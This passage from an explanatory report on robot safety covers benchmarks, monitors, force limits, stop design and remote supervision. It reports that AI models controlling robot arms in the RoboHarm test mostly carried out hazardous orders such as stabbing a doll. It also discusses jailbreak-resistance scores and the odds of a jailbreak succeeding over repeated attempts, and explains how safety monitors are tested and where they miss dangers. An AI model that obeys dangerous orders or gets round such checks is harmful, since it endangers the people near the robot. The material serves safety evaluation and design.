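Learned models have picked up much of this common sense from text and images, but they don't always act on it. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test that put three AI models in control of real two-armed robots and gave them five hazardous tasks. The experiments included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*). The researchers used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

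*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The 97% in Downing's headline doesn't match this count unless some robots moved despite a refusal, since 22 refusals would otherwise leave at most 93%. On either figure, a deployer can't count on the model to refuse a dangerous order.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

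Google DeepMind has developed a series of semantic safety tests named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, contains 500,000 situations and three million instructions, drawn partly from hospital injury reports. The researchers also generated "constitutions", written rules that a model has to follow when it judges an action. The best result matched people's judgement 84.3% of the time.

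The second version added images and video of scenes as they turn dangerous. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models understand, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child, and whether a model that has noticed a danger will intervene.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test for models that direct a robot by giving orders to other software. It measures whether a model refuses to pass on unsafe orders, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. The company released it alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a second model. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety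 instructions and detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid robot when a person came close, and resumed work only when the area was clear.

That ability is useful, but it can't replace a protective stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. Timing is one reason for caution. When Hansen and Xu tested how precisely the model could tell when a key event happened in a video, its answers were off by 0.96 s on average, almost as long as the one-second braking delay in the Tempe car.

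The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It measures whether a robot's model resists prompts written to get around its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a score of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, not the one that moves the robot's arms. If each attempt has an independent one-in-200 chance of working, somebody who makes 140 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The score is far better than the refusal rate in RoboHarm, but the two aren't directly comparable because RoboHarm counted refusals of plain orders and used different models.

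### The monitor's blind spots

A safety monitor can miss a danger that is not on its list of forbidden states or that its sensors fail to detect. A distance rule doesn't catch the hot pan because no designer wrote a rule about pans. Even a perfect rule doesn't protect a picker whom the scanner misses.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) notes that blocking forbidden actions works well against explicit hazards, but it stops the task and works less well when a harmless instruction becomes dangerous partway through. If a carton starts leaking acid while the robot is carrying it, halting leaves the acid dripping in the aisle. The robot needs a fallback, such as setting the carton down in a tray and calling the supervisor.

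The objection is correct, but an incomplete list of rules is still easier to check than a learned controller. A safety engineer can read 30 rules in an afternoon and notice that none of them mentions leaks, but nobody can find such a gap by reading a neural network.

Designers can also list what the robot is allowed to do, rather than what it is forbidden to do. The warehouse could let its robots set cartons down only on listed shelves and packing bays, and use each carton's barcode to check which goods may go there. This would keep the drain cleaner away from the baby food without any software that can recognise poison. It would also keep cartons away from heaters, even if nobody had considered that danger, because the floor beside a heater isn't on the list. The method works because a warehouse has a limited number of places and goods. In a family home, where almost any object can end up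 almost anywhere, a list of permitted actions would either leave gaps or make the robot useless.

Robots in homes therefore need a learned model's judgement as well, and designers must decide how much authority to give it. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model directs a humanoid under five numerical rules, such as a limit of 30% speed when a person is less than 1 m away. The model receives the rules once, at the start, and a separate monitor checks whether it still follows them. Ordinary code can easily enforce rules this exact, and should do so on an actual robot. The paper's case for using a language model rests on rules that depend on context, which are planned for later tests.

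Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* similarly advises developers to combine the movement model with a reasoning model for semantic safety and separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The safest way to connect them is to let the reasoning model add restrictions but never remove any. It can then block an action involving the hot pan, but it can't override the scanner when a person is in the way. Its mistakes will mostly cause delays, although staff would be tempted to switch it off if it blocked too many actions needlessly.

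The sensors can still fail or miss someone. Giving the monitor its own scanner removes some of the faults it would otherwise share with the main controller, and treating missing data as a person in the way protects people when a scanner stops working. Neither measure helps if both sets of sensors miss a picker. The remaining protection then is for the robot to be slow and light enough to do little harm.

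### Trying out a monitor

If a manufacturer claims that the monitor works whatever the learned controller does, a reviewer can test the claim. An engineer clears the aisle of people, replaces the learned controller with a program that always commands full speed ahead, and points the robot at a foam dummy. The robot should still stop in time. If it hits the dummy, its safety depended on the learned controller behaving well, which nobody has been able to verify.

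The engineer can then repeat the test on a damp floor and with the heaviest permitted carton, since both can lengthen the stopping distance. The robot should also stop if the engineer unplugs the monitor's scanner while the robot is moving.

The monitor's log can also reveal problems. Dozens of interventions a day suggest that the main controller needs the monitor for ordinary driving. If the log shows no interventions in six months, either the controller is excellent or the monitor may not be connected, and a test with the foam dummy will show which is true.

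## Limiting speed, distance and force, and stopping safely

A robot that is slow, light or far enough away can make a mistake without hurting anyone. Engineers set limits on speed, distance and force in two ways. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force below a set value. ISO published detailed calculations for both in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated that specification. The distance formula is now in a binding annex, and the force limits are in an advisory one.

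The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because the whole application determines whether people can safely work beside a robot. For example, a light arm with rounded edges can injure someone when it holds a knife.

### The separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which is shortened here by combining two measuring errors into *Z*:

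*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 1.28 m | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.25) = 0.72 m |
| *S*ᵣ | How far the robot drives before its brakes act | 0.24 m | 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | How far it travels while braking | 0.36 m | 0.06 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
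| *Z* | Error in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| *S*ₚ | Total | 2.08 m | 1.08 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of each total. The calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s unless the robot measures the person's actual speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The warehouse robot can stop within 60 cm, but a picker can walk more than twice that far in the 0.8 s the robot takes to stop.

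Stronger brakes shorten both the robot's path and the time the person can walk before the robot stops. At top speed, doubling the braking force would reduce the distance from 2.08 m to 1.42 m, while halving the reaction time would reduce it only to 1.80 m.

A quick check can catch errors in a supplier's calculation. If a robot slows evenly, its braking distance is half its starting speed multiplied by its braking time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example of an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. The calculated separation distance is 24 cm, before any allowance for reaching in or for error in the person's position. This includes a braking distance of 5 cm, but an arm that slowed evenly would travel 25 cm while braking, so the separation distance should be 44 cm.

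Ordinary events can also make the inputs wrong. If water on the floor halves the warehouse robot's braking force, the distance the robot needs rises to 3.40 m. If a picker can reach 70 cm over the scanner's plane before it detects them, the distance needed on a dry floor rises to 2.73 m. If someone runs at the robot at 3 m/s, a 2.08 m zone is too short, and the robot could still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when they collide.

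Brakes also weaken with wear. If the warehouse robot's braking fell from 2 to 1.5 m/s², it would have to reduce its top speed to about 0.98 m/s to keep within the same 2.08 m. Hartmann and colleagues list limits on stopping time and stopping distance among the new safety functions in the 2025 edition.

### Slowing down near people

The formula also works in reverse. If the robot knows how far away a person is, it can calculate the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives the equation. For the warehouse robot, with a picker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, it gives these limits:

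| Distance to the picker | Highest speed towards the picker |
|---|---|
| 2.08 m or more | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 0.81 m/s |
| 1.08 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.52 m or less | 0 |

Many factories use a simpler rule with two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at normal speed while the warning field is empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has entered it, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the warehouse put the two boundaries at 2.08 m and 0.52 m, the robot would drive at 0.75 m/s when a picker was 1.5 m away. This is slightly slower than the table allows, so the simpler rule is safe and loses little time.

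A fixed speed limit near people is even easier to check. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a maximum of 0.5 m/s. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), which interviews one of the drafters, puts this at about half an adult's strolling pace. The article also calls the limit a "red line", but it is only a recommendation.

The same standards expect a humanoid to be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on level ground without a load. It therefore has to detect people so that it can slow down near them. It still needs a separation distance at lower speeds, because even at 0.5 m/s the warehouse robot has to begin stopping when a picker is 1.08 m away. A humanoid that takes longer to stop would need a longer distance.

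### How hard a robot may hit someone

A picker cannot take a carton from the robot's arm while staying 52 cm away from it. If the arm keeps moving when people are that close, the designer has to assume it will sometimes hit them and make sure any contact is gentle.

ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot that the person feels, the other is the part of the body that the robot hits, and the spring is the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the speed limit from this model in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*:

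1. The robot, with mass *m*ᵣ, hits a stationary body part, with mass *m*ₕ, at speed *v*.
2. The tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak.
3. The robot has lost kinetic energy. Some of it now moves the body part, and the rest, ½μ*v*², has gone into compressing the tissue. Here μ combines the two masses: μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).
4. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores the energy *F*²/2*k*.
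5. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*k*μ)

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N for sustained contact, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the force in a brief impact, or 280 N. With the warehouse arm's 20 kg, the reduced mass μ is 13.3 kg and the speed limit is 280 / √(25,000 × 13.3), or about 0.49 m/s.

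At that speed the chest would compress by about 11 mm. At the robot's top speed of 1.2 m/s, the force would be about 690 N, nearly two and a half times the limit. China's 0.5 m/s happens to be almost exactly the limit for this arm, but a fixed speed doesn't account for mass. A humanoid that hit someone with 60 kg of moving mass would have to stay below 0.36 m/s.

The limit has to apply before contact because braking afterwards is too late. In this model, the force peaks about 36 ms after the arm touches the chest, but the warehouse robot's brakes don't act for 200 ms. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) likewise notes that stopping a robot when it detects contact reduces the pressure that follows but does little to reduce the initial impact.

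### Trapped bodies, heads and heavy loads

A person with a shelf behind them can't recoil, so more of the robot's energy goes into their body and the lower limit for sustained contact applies. Putting that limit, 140 N, into the same formula gives the warehouse arm a maximum speed of 0.24 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that this is too fast because the formula still assumes the chest can move away. If it can't, the limit is 0.20 m/s. That is the sensible limit in a warehouse aisle, where almost everyone has a shelf behind them.

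*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that a robot's brief strike on a trapped body part partly fits the definitions of both brief impact and sustained contact. It compares four ways to interpret the rules for this case. An integrator should therefore state which interpretation a speed limit is based on.

The head has much stricter limits, and ISO/TS 15066 doesn't double them for brief impacts. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg could touch a face at up to about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the head might be trapped. The heavier warehouse arm would have to move even more slowly. This matters for kneeling pickers, whose heads are at the height where the arm lifts cartons.

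The robot's effective mass also depends on what it is doing. ISO/TS 15066 lets designers estimate it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains. If the warehouse arm has 24 kg of moving parts and carries an 8 kg carton, its effective mass is 12 + 8 = 20 kg. Without the carton, it could move at up to 0.58 m/s near someone's chest. But if the wheeled base drives the outstretched arm into a picker, much of the base's mass adds to the impact. If that raises the effective mass to 200 kg, the limit falls to 0.31 m/s.

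Shape also matters because a small contact area concentrates the force. Zanella and colleagues point out that where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. A smooth, padded arm may therefore pass a test that it would fail while holding a carton with one corner pointing forward.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets lower requirements for the safety functions of small robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has an arm weighing at most 10 kg and can exert no more than 50 N of force and move no faster than 0.25 m/s. Its safety functions may have performance level b, while larger robots generally need level d. The warehouse arm is too heavy for Class I at any speed.

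### Where the force limits come from

The limits are based on the pressure at which contact begins to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this by slowly pressing a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. ISO/TS 15066 combined their results with earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried the limits into the 2025 edition unchanged.

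Basing the limits on pain provides a margin of safety, because pressure usually hurts before it injures. It also avoids the shortage of injury data, since researchers can't deliberately injure volunteers, and much of what is known about injuries comes from dead bodies, crash dummies and accident reconstructions. But the pain tests used a small sample that included no children or frail people. The tests were also slow and didn't measure how people respond to a sudden blow, so the doubled limits are based on separate evidence.

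ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that the data are limited and that its values may change. Later researchers have measured pain in controlled impacts and distinguished the onset of pain from the most that people can bear. Zanella and colleagues consider these results closer to real collisions. The estimate of the robot's effective mass is also disputed. It is often too high, which makes robots needlessly slow, but in some arm positions it is too low, which makes the speed limit unsafe.

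Assumptions about how a robot might hit someone have a large effect on productivity. Zanella and colleagues found that treating every contact as a blow to a trapped face limited their research arm to less than a tenth of the speed it could use when the only possible contact was with the arm or torso of someone who wasn't trapped. Manufacturers will be tempted to claim the higher speed, but to do so they have to show that the robot can reliably recognise body parts and obstacles behind people, which is harder than detecting that someone is there.

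Some designers limit energy instead of speed. The chest in the example stores about 1.6 J when compressed with a force of 280 N. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses an "energy tank", software that gives the controller a fixed budget of energy for moving the robot. Like a control barrier function, it works with learned controllers. Zanella and colleagues warn that an overfilled tank never runs low, so it doesn't limit the robot. A robot within its energy limit can still move suddenly and dangerously if it releases the energy quickly.

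Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure force and pressure, not just calculate them, when an application relies on power and force limiting. They expect this to raise costs even for simple applications, and suggest that in faster ones it will often be better to keep people and robots apart.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

In a lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI, former company safety engineer Robert Gruendel alleges that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure has denied his allegations. Yang and colleagues (2026) still describe the claim as an allegation, and it remains one unless a court upholds it or someone publishes the measurements.

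Even if the figure is correct, it describes what the robot's motors can do, not how the robot moves at work. Many industrial arms could also break a skull, so factories fence them off or limit their speed. Anyone buying a humanoid to work without a fence should ask which safety function limits its speed and force near people, and whether that function still works when the main software fails. The buyer should also ask for the forces measured at head height.

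### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

The robot's own safety functions trigger a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop. If a picker needs one second to notice a problem and press the button, the warehouse robot travels 1.2 m before it begins to stop. An emergency stop is therefore a backup for the protective stop and can't replace it.

Emergency stops and protective stops also differ in how the robot restarts. After an emergency stop, someone has to reset the button and then give a separate command to start. After a protective stop, the robot may continue by itself once the person has left, if the risk assessment allows it. It shouldn't continue by itself after a jam, because a picker's hand may still be behind the carton.

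Either kind of stop can cut the power or leave it on. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines stop categories 0, 1 and 2 and allows only 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loses motor power immediately | It may coast, drop its load or fall over |
| 1 | The motors stay on while the robot slows down, then lose power | The controls have to keep working until it has stopped |
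| 2 | The motors slow the robot down and stay on | A fault could make it move again |

A category 2 stop suits a robot that is waiting for a picker to walk past with a trolley, because the robot can hold its carton steady and then continue at once. A separate function called monitored standstill makes this safe by checking that the robot isn't moving and cutting the power if it moves.

Wireless stop buttons need special care because a picker may press one that is out of range or paired with a different robot. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition has requirements for wireless handheld controls on pairing, detecting a lost signal and identifying which robot a control belongs to. Usually, the control sends a constant signal and the robot stops when it loses that signal.

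### When cutting the power is dangerous

If the arm drops an 8 kg carton from 1.6 m above the floor and it falls 60 cm onto the head of a kneeling picker, it hits with about 47 J of energy. This is 30 times the energy the chest may absorb under the force limit, and the head tolerates less.

Designers can keep a robot arm from falling in a power failure by using brakes that springs close when the motors lose power. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition newly requires arms to stay in a safe position when the power fails. Designers also need to consider the gripper. If it holds cartons by suction and the pump stops, a carton may fall even if the arm stays in place.

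If a robot's arm has pinned someone against a shelf, cutting the power makes the brakes lock the arm in place, so it keeps pressing on the person. The robot therefore needs a clearly marked way to release the brakes by hand. Staff need to know to support the arm before releasing the brakes, because it may drop.

Brakes alone can't keep a legged robot upright, because it needs power to balance. If a 1.7 m humanoid fell over without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It could strike anyone within 1.7 m, or further away if its arms were outstretched.

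### What Agility's Digit does instead

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries goods in warehouses and factories. In *Built for the Real World*, the company describes how it learned that a safety device can create a new hazard. An early Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed.

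The next version of Digit carried its own safety controller and had a category 1 stop, which also worked if communication failed. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep power until the robot can stop gently without falling. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the safety controller's functions meet performance level d. Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the robots behind barriers.

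Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits down if necessary. It also signals with light and sound before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

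Kneeling is a sensible safe state for a legged robot. It lowers the robot's center of mass and shortens any fall, so cutting the power is less risky. Agility calls its approach "cooperative safety" and says that its robot Digit will share a space with people "at a safe distance". Safety therefore depends on keeping Digit and people apart, and Agility's description isn't a claim that Digit can safely bump into someone.

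A person may keep walking while a humanoid kneels, so each extra second adds 1.6 m to the separation distance. If a humanoid needed 2 s to stop and kneel after a reaction time of 0.2 s, an approaching picker could cover 3.5 m before the robot finished. A robot that meets someone at a blind corner won't have that much room. Kneeling also requires working leg motors, so it offers little protection against a broken knee joint or a sudden loss of battery power.

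Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of work, according to Claims Journal. This experience is useful, but earlier models gained it behind barriers. Even 65,000 hours around people without a dangerous failure would fall far short of the three million hours needed to demonstrate level d by experience alone. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than wheeled machines. Deployers who don't need legged robots can avoid the problem of falling by buying wheeled ones.

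### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her, and then stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m before it stopped again.

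California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. Yang and colleagues report that Cruise also paid a settlement of several million dollars.

The car was in a safer state after its first stop than after it moved again. The designers had let the software act on its classification of the crash before it had established that nobody was under the car.

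Better classification would have helped, but a stronger reason to change the rule is that a car that moves off with someone underneath may kill them, while one that stays put after a minor bump delays traffic for a few minutes. Waiting for a person to check would be the better choice after any impact that might involve a pedestrian, even if the software classified 99 crashes out of 100 correctly.

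The warehouse robot needs rules of the same kind, which its designers should write down separately for each event:

| What has happened | Safe state | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A picker steps into the robot's path | Stop and hold the carton | Cutting power to the gripper |
| The robot has hit something unexpected | Stay still until a person has looked around and under it | Moving aside to clear the aisle |
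| The arm has pinned someone | Stop pushing and let staff free the arm by hand | Locking the arm with no way to release it |
| The fire alarm sounds and the robot has hit nothing | Drive slowly to the side, clear of the exit, if the scanner shows a free path | Stopping in front of the exit |

Two of these rules can conflict if the robot hits something in front of a fire exit just as the alarm sounds. It should stay still, because a person may be underneath it. Staff need to be able to check underneath, then release its wheel brakes and push it away.

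A reviewer can test the choice of safe state by placing a foam dummy's leg against the robot's front edge and triggering the collision sensor. The robot should not move again until someone resets it. The reviewer can then mark the floor and measure how far the robot travels while stopping from top speed with the heaviest carton on board. If it needs more than 60 cm, the 2.08 m zone is too short.

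## Supervising robots and taking over control

A torn carton, a stray pallet or a blocked aisle can leave a warehouse robot safe but stuck. A supervisor then has to solve the problem, often from another room. Their options depend on what the robot shows them and which commands it accepts.

### Four ways to supervise

| Mode | What the supervisor needs to see | What they send | If they don't respond |
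|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | Live video all around the robot, its speed and the state of the link | Continuous steering and speed commands | The robot has to stop |
| Approving proposals | The situation and the action the robot proposes | Yes, no or a different suggestion | The robot waits |
| Setting goals | A current map, the list of jobs and any closed aisles | A destination, or a ban on an aisle | The robot carries on with its last job |
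| Watching, with power to stop | The position and movement of every robot, and alerts | Stop and restart | The robot carries on |

The names for these modes vary. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that one United Nations document uses "remote management" for a group of tasks that includes remote driving, while a research review uses it only for tasks other than driving.

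Job titles also don't show whether remote staff can drive a vehicle. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its "remote assistance specialists" can only offer information or advice. Tesla told Markey that its "remote assistance operators" can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of commands a robot accepts.

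Approving proposals can be unsafe, although it looks like the safest mode because the robot still does the driving. A robot asks when it is unsure, so it may not notice that the answer is wrong. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo driverless taxi that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the taxi incorrect information. In the warehouse, a supervisor's approval should be able to change the robot's route but never cancel its protective stop.

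### What EU law lets a supervisor do

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may control it through its "supervisory function" only by stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. It must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them when a dangerous situation needs their attention. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active.

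The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the Regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent". But a map that shows the robot only as a dot is unlikely to count as a complete view, since it doesn't show a picker standing beside the robot.

The list does not include sending a robot to bay 12 or steering it around a pallet, so job orders would have to reach the robot some other way, such as through the fleet software. Someone who guides a machine by remote control is a driver under the Regulation's definition, and remote-controlled machines have their own rules.

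Read literally, the text also bars supervisors from stopping a robot they can't see, so a supervisor whose video had just frozen would not be allowed to press stop. Designers can avoid this by making the robot stop automatically when the video fails.

The Regulation requires protections for people that do not depend on the supervisor. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a guarded zone, detect people and obstacles itself, or both. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order. If a supervisor orders a robot to the side of the aisle and a picker is in the way, the robot must still stop.

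### Too slow to prevent a collision

Suppose the video takes 0.15 s to reach the supervisor, the supervisor needs 2 s to notice the danger and press the button, and the stop command takes 0.15 s to reach the robot. In those 2.3 s, the warehouse robot travels 2.76 m at top speed, and it travels another 36 cm while braking. When its own scanner triggers the stop, it travels only 60 cm in total.

The picker may be moving too. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 4.64 m in the 2.9 s before it stops. With the usual allowances for reach and measuring error, the supervisor has to see the danger while the picker is still about 8 m away, compared with 2.08 m for the robot's own protective stop. If each robot meets 20 people an hour, the fleet has 400 encounters an hour, or one every nine seconds. A remote supervisor therefore can't be the last protection against hitting someone.

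The assumed delay is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 ms for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected average delays of 100 to 300 ms, and a worst case of 500 ms from the shuttle company May Mobility. The office criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay.

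That criticism would matter more if the staff drove the cars. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 10 m in 2.3 s, and every extra tenth of a second adds 45 cm. But when a stationary car is waiting for advice, a tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the wait for someone to become free.

If a supervisor has to drive the warehouse robot remotely, it should go no faster than about 0.25 m/s so that it can stop within 60 cm despite the 2.3 s delay. Its scanner should also stay on, because the supervisor may not see a picker kneeling behind the robot.

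### How many robots can one person supervise?

If each robot requests help twice an hour and each request takes 1.5 minutes to resolve, 10 robots take up 30 minutes of a supervisor's hour, and 20 robots take up all 60.

Requests from robots arrive at random times, and a supervisor can't use a quiet five minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived yet. A supervisor with 20 robots has no spare time to catch up, so the queue grows without limit.

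Delays become long well before that point. If the supervisor is busy for a share *u* of the time and each request takes *t* minutes on average, a standard formula for random requests of varying length gives the average wait:

wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Robots per supervisor | Share of the hour filled | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
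| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is. In reality, a stuck robot doesn't send another request while it waits, so the waits would be shorter. Even after correcting for this, about three of the 20 robots would be standing still at any moment, waiting for help or receiving it.

The calculation also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to understand each new situation. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, lists this delay in switching between vehicles as an open problem and raises the question of how many extra staff a control room needs while one person is taking over a vehicle. If a supervisor with ten robots spends 15 minutes steering one of them out of a blocked aisle, the other nine will send four or five requests in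 the meantime.

The biggest danger is that requests may not be independent. If the lights fail and all 20 robots ask for help at once, the last will wait 28.5 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

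According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), some traffic lights were out by noon, and the cars handled the outages for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under state rules as needing outside help, although Waymo points out that congestion and other drivers caused some of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stops with cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two.

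The company's telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and, in at least one case, waited 53 minutes. A California law now requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

The confirmation rule was cautious and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company introduced the rule early on and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the rule didn't suit a large fleet, because one event could make hundreds of cars request the same confirmation. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

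Staff may not be able to clear a traffic jam by answering each car separately. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Notifying the fleet is a better remedy than extra staff alone because it removes most of the requests. Waymo said it had also improved emergency staffing, but gave no numbers at a city hearing in March 2026.

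The remedy only addresses power cuts, and other events can still stop many cars at once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July led the mayor to ask for statewide rules on major events and emergencies. In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

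During a power cut, the warehouse robots are meant to pull over and wait. This also means the supervisor can receive one message that the lights have failed instead of 20 separate requests for help.

### Attention and takeover

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In experiments that grew out of wartime work on radar, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe also had little to do for most of her drive, and she looked up too late.

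Takeover experiments instead test how well people respond to a signal to take back control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes one in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Participants did a memory task while the car drove itself. After a random interval of 30 to 60 seconds, the car signalled them to take over, with a collision 7 seconds away. Each person did this nine times, in an order chosen to limit the effects of practice. They also rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds.

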